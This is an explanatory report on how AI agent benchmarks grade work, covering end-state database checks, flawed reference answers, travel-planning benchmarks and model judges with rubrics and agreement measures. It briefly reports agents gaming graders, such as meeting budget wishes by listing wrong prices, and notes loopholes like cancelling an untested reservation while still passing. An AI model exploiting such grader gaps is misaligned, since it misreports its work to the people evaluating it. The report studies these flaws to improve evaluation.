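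On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 disagreements were false rejections and three were false acceptances. In one false rejection, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The database was correct and the agent had made all five expected calls, but the grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

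In one of the false acceptances, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the customer to a human without making the returns. The grader accepted this because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. The experts may well be right that the agent failed, but the benchmark's builders evidently didn't expect a return, and the audit doesn't explain why they were mistaken.

Such details matter because the experts' verdicts are the standard here. The review took 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three experts read every record, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. The audit also lists the cancelled-flights case under retail tasks, which suggests some carelessness. The 18.5% is therefore rough, and it applies only to the two models whose attempts the experts reviewed.

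### Why one benchmark's score varied by 19 points

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 passes). The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points, so a lead of a few points on this benchmark can easily be luck.

The grader contributes to this spread. For each task, it first calls a language model to list the key points a good attempt should cover, then calls it again to judge the attempt against that list. People wrote lists of steps for the tasks, but the software uses them only if the first call fails. The grader can therefore judge the same work against a strict list in one run and a lenient one in the next. By default the judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the one the benchmark's paper recommends.

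But the agent's work also varied from run to run, so the 23 scores can't separate the two causes. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this and say a proper test would grade the same set of trajectories repeatedly.

If the agent had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, or lower if it always passed some tasks and always failed others. The observed 5.4 points suggests that few tasks had a consistent result, or that something affected whole runs at once, such as a tool being unavailable for a time.

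### Fixed checks first, then a limited judge

As a remedy, Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which grades in two stages. First, a script checks the final state for specific facts, and the attempt fails if any required fact is missing. Then a model judge, which can't overturn a failed check, assesses only what the script can't test, such as whether the agent explained the result clearly or followed the policy.

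For the booking, the script would test that the flight is on 12 May, that the reservation has two extra bags and that no other reservation has changed. The judge would decide whether the agent told the passenger the right price. An agent that left out a bag would fail however fluent its reply was, and a harmless extra log entry wouldn't affect the grade unless a test checked for it. But if the builders forgot to test the other reservations, an agent could cancel one and still pass.

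On 70 tasks with six models, the Tool-Veritas grader agreed with experts on 401 of 420 attempts, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the grader rejected an attempt that the experts accepted. This agreement rate is higher than the 69% to 90% in the audit, but Vaghasiya and colleagues tested their own tool on their own tasks with different models, and they don't present the figures as a controlled comparison. The tasks also seem easy, since GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 64 of the 70 according to the experts.

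Even this small number of errors affected the ranking. The experts credited GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4o mini with 64 tasks each, but Tool-Veritas gave them official scores of 62, 61 and 58.

### Failed attempts at web and desktop tasks

An agent can also change records by clicking through a website or a desktop program, and the grader can inspect the result in the same way. The July audit by Dong and colleagues covered 150 attempts that five such benchmarks had marked as failures. It found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%), because the agent had succeeded in 16 cases and the task was broken in seven.

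| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One OSWorld task required information about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench uses the live web, where some agents encountered search engines that did not work or tests designed to block bots.

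Two models labelled all 150 attempts. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of labels. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for chance in the sample but not for differences between reviewers.

WorkArena is the only one of the five benchmarks whose grader gave no wrong verdicts. Its tasks use ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage requests and equipment, and its grader checks specific fields in ServiceNow's records. If the task is to file a request with high priority, the grader checks whether the priority field has that value, regardless of which buttons the agent pressed. WebArena's grader often has to interpret a written answer, and a correct answer is more likely to come in a form the grader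 doesn't expect.

This explanation is plausible, but 24 cases are too few to establish it. If 12% of WorkArena's fail verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no errors about one time in 20. The audit covered five benchmarks, which made it more likely that at least one would show no errors by chance. AssistantBench also had no false rejections, although it compares free-form answers from the web with a stored text. Its five wrong verdicts all came from broken tasks.

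The share of fail verdicts that are wrong also depends on how often the agents succeed. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct attempts and never accepts an incorrect one. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks, 23% of the fail verdicts will be wrong. If it completes only 5%, about 1% will be wrong. In one of the WorkArena failures, the agent clicked the same link 27 times while the screen showed "No Results". If most of the sampled agents were that weak, even a poor grader would have looked reliable. The audit also examined only failures, so it can't show whether WorkArena passes incorrect attempts.

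### When the reference answer breaks the policy

Structured records don't help if the grader applies the wrong rule to them. WorkArena++, WorkArena's successor, includes a task in which the agent schedules a series of requests with at most one hour between them. In their November audit of nine benchmarks whose tasks involve applying written policies, Xiao and Cai found that the grader allows gaps of up to 24 hours. It accepted a schedule they gave it with a two-hour gap.

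In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated firm, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether a $10,000 budget is enough. The grader checks only the totals. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but the opposite conclusions, such as that $11,917 was within budget, and the grader gave these replies full marks. When they instead changed one total by a dollar, the score fell to 0.25. Because they wrote the replies themselves, the test doesn't measure how often real agents benefit from this fault.

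Other benchmarks reject answers that follow the policy. In RuleArena Tax, a model uses tax forms to calculate how much a person owes. One line of the form requires subtracting one amount from another and entering zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers left out this rule. In one case it subtracted $8,192 from $7,102 and carried the result, −$1,090, into the later steps. The reference answer was a refund of $387, so a model that followed the form and correctly answered that the taxpayer owed $703 got no credit.

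Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then regraded the responses of three models without changing them:

| Model | Accepted with original answers | Accepted with corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

The ranking stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four. Most of the newly accepted responses had explicitly applied the rule that the benchmark's program ignored. Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks and cases deliberately, so their findings don't measure how common such errors are.

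τ-bench wasn't one of the nine benchmarks, but end-state checks are open to the same kind of error because their target comes from running the reference calls. A successful run shows that the calls are possible, not that they follow the policy. In τ-bench's banking extension, one reference refund was $8 until the developers raised it to $14.50 to take account of a free cash-machine allowance. Before that correction, an agent that refunded the right amount would have left a database that didn't match.

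## How can a travel plan be graded when many plans would do?

A grader can compare a finished booking with a target database, but a trip plan is a document, and even a modest request can have thousands of good answers. Suppose a couple and their eight-year-old daughter want to fly to Lisbon for three days and spend at most $2,000 in total. An agent might give them any of these plans:

| Plan | Hotel | Main activities | Cost |
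|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium plan | In the centre, with child-friendly rooms | Aquarium, tram ride, tile museum | $1,850 |
| Beach plan | On the coast, with a pool and a playground | Castle, boat trip, beach | $1,600 |
| Late plan | Same as the aquarium plan | Same, but the aquarium visit starts two hours after closing time | $1,850 |

The aquarium plan and the beach plan would both suit the family, but the late plan would leave them outside a locked door. A good grader should accept the first two and reject the late one.

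### Puzzles with a single solution

If a benchmark stored the aquarium plan and used exact match, it would reject both the late plan and the beach plan. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) still uses exact match, but each request contains enough constraints to leave only one possible itinerary. The agent decides only the order of the cities and the days of the flights, not hotels, meals or sights.

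In one example, a traveller has 14 days for Helsinki (5 days), Barcelona (5) and Florence (6). That makes 16 days, but each of the two flight days counts for both cities. Direct flights connect only Helsinki with Barcelona and Barcelona with Florence, so Barcelona has to come in the middle. The traveller also wants to meet a friend in Florence between day 9 and day 14, so Florence has to come last. Without the friend, the reverse order would be just as good, but exact-match grading would reject it.

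The scoring script picks out the day, departure city and arrival city of each flight, and all of them must match the stored plan. It finds these details by looking for a fixed sentence pattern, which the model learns from five solved examples in its instructions. A model that found the right itinerary but worded it differently could still fail.

Zheng and colleagues read ten of the GPT-4o trips that had been marked wrong, a tiny sample, and found that all ten did break a constraint. Seven used flights that didn't exist and three had the wrong dates.

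Another task in the benchmark asks the model to plan a day in San Francisco to meet as many friends as possible. A single stored answer is harder to defend for this task. In the paper's example, the visitor can see John in the morning and then either Joseph or Andrew, but doesn't have time for both. The stored answer includes Joseph. Under the exact-match grading that the paper describes, a model that chose Andrew would fail, even though its plan also met two friends.

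In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% of the trips and GPT-4 solved 31.1%, and no model reached 5% on trips with ten cities. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have since saturated the benchmark. These scores are of little use to the Lisbon family, because nobody can turn their request into such a puzzle without first specifying the hotel, the sights and every meal, by which point the family would have planned the trip themselves.

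### Thirteen constraints

TravelPlanner leaves the choices open and checks whether the plan breaks any rules. Eight of its rules are what Xie and colleagues call commonsense constraints:

- Everything in the plan exists in the benchmark's records.
- Nothing essential is missing, such as a place to sleep.
- Each day's activities are in that day's city.
- The route between cities is reasonable.
- No restaurant appears twice.
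- No attraction appears twice.
- The means of transport don't conflict, as they would if the traveller drove out in their own car and flew on from there.
- Each stay is as long as the accommodation's minimum.

The other five constraints come from the traveller's request and cover the budget, house rules (on pets or smoking, for example), room type, cuisine and transport. A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint that applies.

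The agents wrote their plans as ordinary text, so GPT-4-Turbo first had to extract the flights, meals, sights and rooms into a structured form that a script could check. If GPT-4-Turbo misread a plan, the script graded the misread version instead of what the agent wrote.

Xie and colleagues report three pass rates. The *micro pass rate* is the share of constraints met, counted across all plans. The *macro pass rate* is the share of plans that met every constraint of one kind, commonsense or explicit. The *final pass rate* is the share of plans that met every constraint. If ten plans each break one of the eight commonsense constraints, the micro pass rate for commonsense constraints is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and the macro pass rate is zero.

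The real results followed the same pattern. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed, its plans met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of the plans met all eight. (If the constraints were independent, about 18% of the plans, or 0.806⁸, would have met all eight.) Only 4.4% of the plans also met the explicit constraints. When the model had to search for the information itself, that share fell to 0.6%.

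Both the aquarium plan and the beach plan would pass TravelPlanner's rules, provided their details were in the records. The late plan would pass too, because none of the 13 constraints concerns opening hours. Some good plans would fail. For example, a plan that took the daughter back on the last evening to a restaurant she had liked on the first would break the rule against repeats. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people may define common sense differently and that their eight common-sense rules reflect their own consensus.

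### A new check for each request

TravelPlanner's scores were low at first, but within months another team raised the success rate to 97% by using a language model to translate each request into formal constraints and a conventional solver to plan the trip. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ChinaTravel*, take this as a sign that a fixed list of constraints is too easy to translate. Real travellers also ask for things that aren't on the list, such as spending at most 1,000 yuan on meals or reaching Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day. TravelPlanner can't check these requests, even when the plan contains all the prices and times.

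ChinaTravel therefore has a small programming language for writing constraints. It offers basic functions, such as the type, cost or end time of an activity, and ways to combine them. If the Lisbon family wanted to spend no more than $300 on lunches and dinners, the check would look roughly like this:

```
meals = 0
for item in all_activities(plan):
    if activity_type(item) in ["lunch", "dinner"]:
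        meals = meals + activity_cost(item)
return meals <= 300
```

A computer can run this check on any plan, including one that nobody anticipated. To be feasible in the benchmark's world, every plan must also satisfy 25 fixed constraints, including opening hours, so ChinaTravel would reject the late plan.

Shao and colleagues found that agents could do well on the traveller's wishes while failing these basic constraints. On the easier requests, one agent built on GPT-4o met all the stated wishes in 70.6% of cases, but none of its plans was feasible. For instance, an agent can stay within any budget by listing the wrong prices. The benchmark therefore also has a measure that credits a plan for meeting wishes only if the plan is feasible, and the agent scored zero on this measure.

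The language can also express preferences as quantities to maximise or minimise, such as the number of attractions or the time spent in transit. A grader can then rank feasible plans, but only if the traveller has said which quantities matter. For example, a plan with more attractions may not be better for a family with a tired eight-year-old.

Each check also depends on how well the request was translated into a rule. Some of the requests that Shao and colleagues collected from the public asked for "local cuisine", which means one style of cooking in Shanghai and another in Beijing. Another request mentioned children who can't eat spicy food, and they took this to rule out Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. That is sensible, but it would reject a plan that took the children to a Sichuan restaurant with mild dishes.

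### An invented world with exact answers

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in making the grading exact. A script invented its 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 real cities, so that prices, routes and opening hours would never change or contradict each other. The agent searches these records through an API and submits a structured plan, so no model has to interpret its text. The benchmark treats anything outside the records as nonexistent, so one agent failed because it planned a visit to the Hagia Sophia in Istanbul, which isn't in them.

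Of the 800 tasks, 533 have a solution and 267 don't. The impossible tasks fall into three equal groups: the traveller asks for a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist, needs a direct flight that no airline operates, or has a budget below the lowest possible cost. The agent must refuse these requests and give the right reason.

A script scores each attempt on up to nine dimensions, without a model judge:

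- whether the plan includes everything the traveller explicitly asked for
- whether it meets the unstated needs of that type of traveller
- whether it covers the right city, on trips to one city
- whether it covers all the cities, on longer trips
- whether it stays within the budget
- whether everything in it exists
- whether visits fall within opening hours
- whether there is enough time to get from place to place
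- whether the agent judged correctly if the task was possible.

The main score is the share of solvable tasks on which an agent gets full marks on every applicable dimension. Among 15 models, GPT-5.6 came first with 46.2%, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 17.1%. The median was 6.6% and the lowest score was zero. Qi and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's models, which were blocked in their region. Refusing impossible tasks was much easier, and GPT-5.6 handled 97.0% of them correctly.

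Every solvable task comes with a reference plan that scores a perfect 1.0. Fifteen people, ten doctoral researchers and five from the travel industry, rated these plans for realism and gave them an average of 4.25 out of 5. Qi and colleagues conclude that any gap between an agent's score and 1.0 is due to the agent and not to a strict scorer. The reference plans prove that these tasks can be solved but, as with hidden tests, they don't prove that the scorer accepts every other good answer.

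Some of TREK's rules reject workable plans. The scorer requires at least 45 minutes between two events on the same day, however near each other the venues are, so a plan that allows 20 minutes between neighbouring museums fails. Agents can look up the required gap with a free tool, but they did so on only 54.6% of attempts. The rule on visit length is deliberately lenient. Each attraction has a minimum visiting time, but enforcing it in full would fail 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans, so the scorer never requires more than an hour. This is partly why the reference plans score 1.0.

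### Deciding what a traveller needs

The most ambitious part of TREK is the scoring of unstated needs. A request may say that the trip is for people "with children" or for "business travelers", and the agent has to work out what they need. The scorer uses a table, hidden from the agent, that lists facilities for 13 types of traveller. The hotel and at least one attraction in each city must have at least one of the facilities listed for the relevant type.

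For people with children, the hotel must have at least one of these: child-friendly rooms, baby cots, stroller storage, diaper tables or nursing rooms. At least one attraction must have family restrooms or nursing rooms. The aquarium plan passes if the aquarium's record mentions family restrooms. The beach plan fails because a pool and a playground aren't on the list. A hotel with baby cots would have passed, even though an eight-year-old doesn't need a cot.

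Other entries are odder. A business traveller must visit at least one attraction with high-speed Wi-Fi. A disabled traveller's hotel needs only one of the listed accessibility features, so a hotel with Braille signs but no ramp passes even if the traveller uses a wheelchair.

Qi and colleagues cite surveys and industry reports to show that families, disabled people and the other groups have distinct needs, but acknowledge that no survey supports the exact lists. They call the lists their "operationalisation" and chose them because a computer can check them. The answers are exact because the researchers stipulated them. An earlier version of the benchmark also stipulated that 19 pairs of traveller types, such as disabled travellers and nightlife enthusiasts, were incompatible. Qi and colleagues withdrew that list after finding that thousands of places suited both types in each pair and that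 several pairs rested on stereotypes.

The table has a large effect on the results. GPT-5.6 missed an unstated need on 53.7% of the tasks that had one, while its next most common failure, too little travel time, affected 13.3%. The published failure rates imply that without this dimension it would have scored between 53% and 86%, depending on how much its other failures overlapped. Qi and colleagues describe unstated needs as the bottleneck for every model they tested. That may be true, but some of the plans marked as failures could include hotels that would have suited the traveller. Asking people to rate the agents' plans would settle the question. Nobody has done this, and Qi and colleagues name it as the most valuable next step.

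A stipulated table still has the advantage of applying the same standard to every agent and producing the same result each time. Anyone who disagrees with an entry can also point to it and propose a better one, which is much harder to do with a model judge's overall rating of a plan.

### What travellers actually type

All these benchmarks assume that the traveller states some requirements. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the travel company Trip.com, checked this against more than 300,000 requests made to the company's public planning tool in one month. In 39.3% of them, the user gave only the destinations and the length of the trip. Another 38.3% included a request in the user's own words, and only 22.4% used the tool's detailed list of preferences.

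The last figure suggests that a checklist is a poor model of how people ask for a trip. The other 77.6% of users may still have had constraints in mind, and someone who writes in their own words may well mention a budget. Free-text requests are also hard to handle with formal constraint languages. One user had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on the Thursday. When Qu and colleagues tried ChinaTravel's planning method on this request, it searched for attractions named "Meeting" and "Rest" and concluded that no plan was possible.

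### First feasibility, then quality

TripScore grades a plan in two stages, the first of which checks it against a set of rules. A plan that has the wrong format or contains invented details gets −3 points. A plan that passes these checks but breaks a commonsense rule, such as one about opening hours, gets 0. A plan that passes every check gets 2 points and moves on to the second stage, so an infeasible plan can never beat a feasible one.

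In the second stage, the plan earns up to 1 point for general quality. This score is a weighted average of seven measures, such as whether the days are neither too full nor too empty, whether sights on the same day are close together and whether the plan includes famous landmarks. For free-text requests, a model judge also scores the plan from 0 to 5 on how well it fits the request, which can add at most 1.4 points.

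The late plan gets 0. Suppose the aquarium plan gets full marks for general quality, and so does the beach plan except that one of its three days has only three hours of activities, below the minimum of four. The measure for full and empty days carries a quarter of the weight, so the beach plan loses a third of that quarter, or about 0.08 points. If the judge rates both plans equally, the aquarium plan wins by that margin. But each point from the judge adds 0.28 to a plan's score, so if the judge gives the beach plan a 5 and the aquarium plan a 4, the beach plan wins by 4.32 to 4.12.

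The ranking of feasible plans therefore depends mostly on the judge when the request is in free text. Qu and colleagues confirmed this by removing the judge's rating and ranking the planning systems again. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### How well does the score match expert opinion?

To set the weights, Qu and colleagues recruited 203 professional travel planners and showed them 1,468 pairs of plans for destinations they knew. Both plans in each pair had already passed the gate. Three planners judged each pair, and each could choose either plan or say that neither was good enough. The researchers then searched for the weights that best reproduced the majority's choices.

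Any two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time, and all three agreed on 59.00% of the pairs. The scorer agreed with the majority on 60.29% of the pairs that had a clear winner.

The 11-point gap between the scorer and the experts understates the difference, because the scorer was more likely to be right by chance. It chose between two plans, so guessing would have been right half the time. The experts had three possible answers, and their published kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, implies that luck alone would have produced about 38% agreement. The scorer is therefore about 10 points better than chance, compared with about 33 points for the experts. The scorer's 95% interval runs from 53.4% to 66.7%, so it may be only slightly better than chance.

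Qu and colleagues also calculate that the scorer reaches 82.1% of the human ceiling, the best result that the experts' inconsistency allows. Their formula assumes three possible answers, but the scorer chooses between only two. By the same formula, tossing a coin, which would score 50%, reaches 66% of the ceiling.

The scorer does better when it compares systems over many trips, because some of its mistakes on individual pairs cancel out. Qu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with four versions of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, using only feasible plans and, for the human verdicts, only pairs on which all three experts agreed:

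| Version of the smaller model | GPT-5.4's win rate according to TripScore | GPT-5.4's win rate according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.6% | 70.1% |
| Trained on GPT-5.4's plans | 58.7% | 54.9% |
| Trained further on its own best plans | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| Trained by trial and error on TripScore's rules | 45.9% | 47.7% |

TripScore and the experts ranked the four versions in the same order. Most of the differences between successive versions are small enough to be chance, but the overall trend is hard to dismiss as chance. The trend also suggests that the model trained on TripScore's rules learned something useful and didn't merely exploit them. In a trial on Trip.com's planning tool, users accepted 16.1% of this model's plans, compared with 7.35% for the general-purpose model it replaced. Some of that gain may have come from producing fewer broken plans rather than more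 appealing ones.

### Feasibility and taste

Rules can determine whether a plan is feasible once the builders have defined "feasible". The builders have to make some arbitrary choices, such as TREK's 45-minute gap, but readers can inspect those choices, and anyone who disputes a closing time can look it up.

Even experts often disagree about which of two feasible plans is better. In the TripScore study, professional trip planners who knew the destinations failed to reach a unanimous verdict on 41% of the pairs. Some of that disagreement probably came from haste or oversight, which better instructions could reduce. But experts who have read both Lisbon plans carefully could still disagree about whether a day at the beach is better than a day of trams and tiles, because the answer for this family depends largely on an eight-year-old whom none of them has met.

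## Can a language model grade what rules cannot?

A script can check a travel budget, but not whether a research report answers the question or an explanation of a bug makes sense. For such checks, benchmark builders often use a *model judge*, a language model that reads an agent's work and grades it. LiveMCPBench, OfficePrism and TripScore all use one for at least part of their grading.

### What a judge reads and returns

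A judge receives the task and grading instructions. It also gets the agent's final output, the trajectory or both, and sometimes a reference solution. These inputs limit which errors it can catch. If an airline agent writes "I have moved your flight", a judge that reads only this message can't verify that the agent made the change. The trajectory would show whether the agent made the necessary tool call, but it is much longer than the message. A reference solution makes facts easier to check, but the judge may then mark down good answers that differ from it.

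The judge's verdict can take several forms:

- a score, such as 4 out of 5
- a preference between two outputs
- a yes or no for each item on a list of criteria.

Scores are convenient, but the difference between a 3 and a 4 is unclear unless the prompt defines each level. Choosing the better of two outputs is often easier, but both may be unacceptable, and comparing every pair among 20 agents takes 190 comparisons per task.

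### Turning a vague goal into separate checks

The list of criteria is a *rubric*, an idea that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace to educational testing. It replaces a vague goal, such as "repair the program well", with questions that a judge can answer one at a time. For the program that crashes on an empty file, hidden tests can check the behaviour, and a rubric can cover the rest:

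| Criterion | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the cause of the crash instead of hiding the error | 5 | Yes | No |
| Adds a test that opens an empty file | 2 | No | Yes |
| Leaves unrelated code alone | 2 | No | Yes |
| Describes the change accurately | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 6/10 = 60% | 5/10 = 50% |

The score is the total weight of the criteria the agent met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If every criterion counts equally, Agent A drops to 50% and Agent B rises to 75%, which reverses their ranking even though the judge's verdicts haven't changed.

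A maintainer who would never accept a repair that hides the error might find any score above zero too generous for Agent B. One solution is to make the most important criterion a gate. *ClawTrack*, a benchmark of office work and similar tasks, gives an attempt zero if the agent did something seriously unsafe, however well it did the rest. Another solution is to subtract points. *Autorubric*, a software framework for building rubric graders, allows a criterion to have a negative weight (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). If Agent A had also deleted an existing test, and the penalty was 3 points, its score would be (6 − 3)/10 = 30%.

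Weights may matter less when there are many criteria. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark with 1,726 criteria, recalculated the scores of 23 agents with equal weights, and the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the original. But its original weights ranged only from 1 to 3, so they left less room for a reversal than the weight of 5 in the table.

Writing good criteria takes a lot of work, so some researchers have tried having a model do it. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by doctors. The model's criteria matched the doctors' poorly when it had no examples to follow, but examples from similar questions brought them closer. Poor criteria can be worse than none. In a test cited by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a carelessly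 generated one.

Scoring parts of an answer separately can also miss what experts care about. On a set of legal tasks that Chen and colleagues cite, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the known order of quality, while comparisons between pairs of answers had a correlation of 0.91.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Suppose a judge and a person each check the same 100 criteria:

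| | Person: met | Person: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 72 | 8 |
| Judge: not met | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 84 of the 100. But each of them answered "met" 80 times, and two graders who gave that answer at random 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the criteria. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two graders covered:

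κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both graders had split their verdicts evenly, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

*Balanced accuracy* addresses the same problem by treating the person as correct, working out the judge's accuracy separately for met and unmet criteria, and averaging the two. In the table, the judge was right on 72 of the 80 met criteria (90%) and 12 of the 20 unmet ones (60%), so its balanced accuracy is 75%. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with the person 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of 0.

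The choice of measure can change how good a judge looks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers that experts had compared. They report that 85% agreement on these pairs amounts to only about 0.48 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, but the kappa appears to include them, so the judges probably had trouble recognising ties.

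### Can judges check a long trajectory?

An agent's work is usually much longer than a chatbot's answer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models judge work of this length. Each of its 2,458 items combines a piece of agents' work, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the work meets it. In 1,615 items, the work is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other 843, it is a coding agent's trajectory, averaging 49,400 tokens and running up to 180 turns.

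The criteria came from existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date or source to compare it with. Two groups of people then labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, a kappa of 0.81. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

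The final labels say that the work met 83% of the coding criteria but only 39% of the research criteria. Peng and colleagues therefore scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which they calculated for each type of criterion and then averaged. These are the results for three of the 18 judges:

| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research reports, overall** | 94.7% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
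| Format | 95.6% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Numbers and dates | 93.8% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| Reasoning | 95.7% | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| Facts | 93.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| **Coding trajectories, overall** | 86.5% | 85.0% | 89.4% |
| Requested result | 84.7% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| Planning and progress | 83.7% | 82.7% | 92.6% |
| Tool use | 90.3% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Rules of the system or project | 87.3% | 89.0% | 88.9% |

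Gemini was the best of the 18 judges on research, and GPT-5.4 was the best on coding. All but the weakest judge did worse on coding than on research. Some judges had particular trouble with criteria about tool use, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 72.1% on them. To check such a criterion, a judge may have to find every relevant call in the trajectory, along with its result.

When Peng and colleagues compared the two groups of annotators with the final labels, the groups' average accuracy was 94.5% on research and 90.5% on coding. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as the average group. On coding, though, the hired annotators (94.8%) were much more accurate than the researchers' own team (86.2%). The comparison also favours people, because any mistake that both groups made became part of the final labels.

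Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the judges' mistakes. Some judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and some added requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one example, an agent had secret instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention the instructions. When a user asked for a password, the agent refused by citing the secret rule. The criterion was that the agent not quote or paraphrase its instructions. The judge marked this criterion as met because the agent had protected the password, but the agent had failed it by citing the rule.

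Grading strictness varied with the task as well as the model. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini and Opus sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Opus was the strict grader.

The effect of a judge's errors depends on how the benchmark combines its verdicts. Suppose a judge grades each criterion correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. If an attempt must meet all ten criteria in a rubric to pass, the judge will pass a flawless attempt only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the grade is the share of criteria met, the same attempt will get 90% on average. An all-or-nothing rule therefore requires a much more accurate judge.

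### Why ClawTrack found closer agreement

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, have a judge grade each turn of a trajectory. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gives the turn a score from 0 to 1 for pursuing the right goal, for efficiency, for use of information and for checking results. The turn's overall score is

goal × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × information + 0.2 × checking).

In one task, an agent looking for a figure in a university paper opened an irrelevant page. That turn scored 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.066. The agent found the right source on its next turn, which scored 0.738.

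To validate the judge, three experts scored 50 turns on the same four dimensions, which gave 200 scores to compare with the judge's. Agreement (kappa) between the judge and the experts' average was 0.851, close to the 0.874 among the experts.

RuVerBench doesn't report kappas for its judges, but they can be roughly estimated from its figures. If GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, its score of 89.4% on coding corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68. By the same method, Gemini's score of 94.7% on research corresponds to about 0.89, higher than ClawTrack's figure. So the two studies differ mainly on coding trajectories.

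The judges' jobs also differed. ClawTrack's judge looks at one turn at a time, while a RuVerBench judge may have to search an entire trajectory for scattered evidence. ClawTrack's rubrics also leave less room for disagreement because they describe what each score means for the particular task. When an agent has to compare three sales files, for instance, it earns a top score for efficiency if it reads all three in a single call and a middling one if it reads them one by one over three turns.

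ClawTrack's figure is also less certain because it comes from only 50 turns and depends on how the researchers rounded the experts' averages into the fixed categories that kappa compares. Agreement shows only that the judge and the experts applied the rubric in the same way. The rubric may still score things that don't matter to the user. For example, an accountant who needed the sales figures might not care how many calls the agent made to read the files.

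### Position, length and self-preference

When a judge compares two outputs, their order can decide the winner. Researchers test for this by showing each pair twice, with the order swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran this test on 1,200 pairs of summaries with each of four judges. Depending on the judge, in 24% to 53% of pairs it chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary.

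Other judges are much less sensitive to order. A fair judge that sees each pair in both orders should pick the first output half the time. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from this by only 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but GPT-5.4 deviated by 8.3 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

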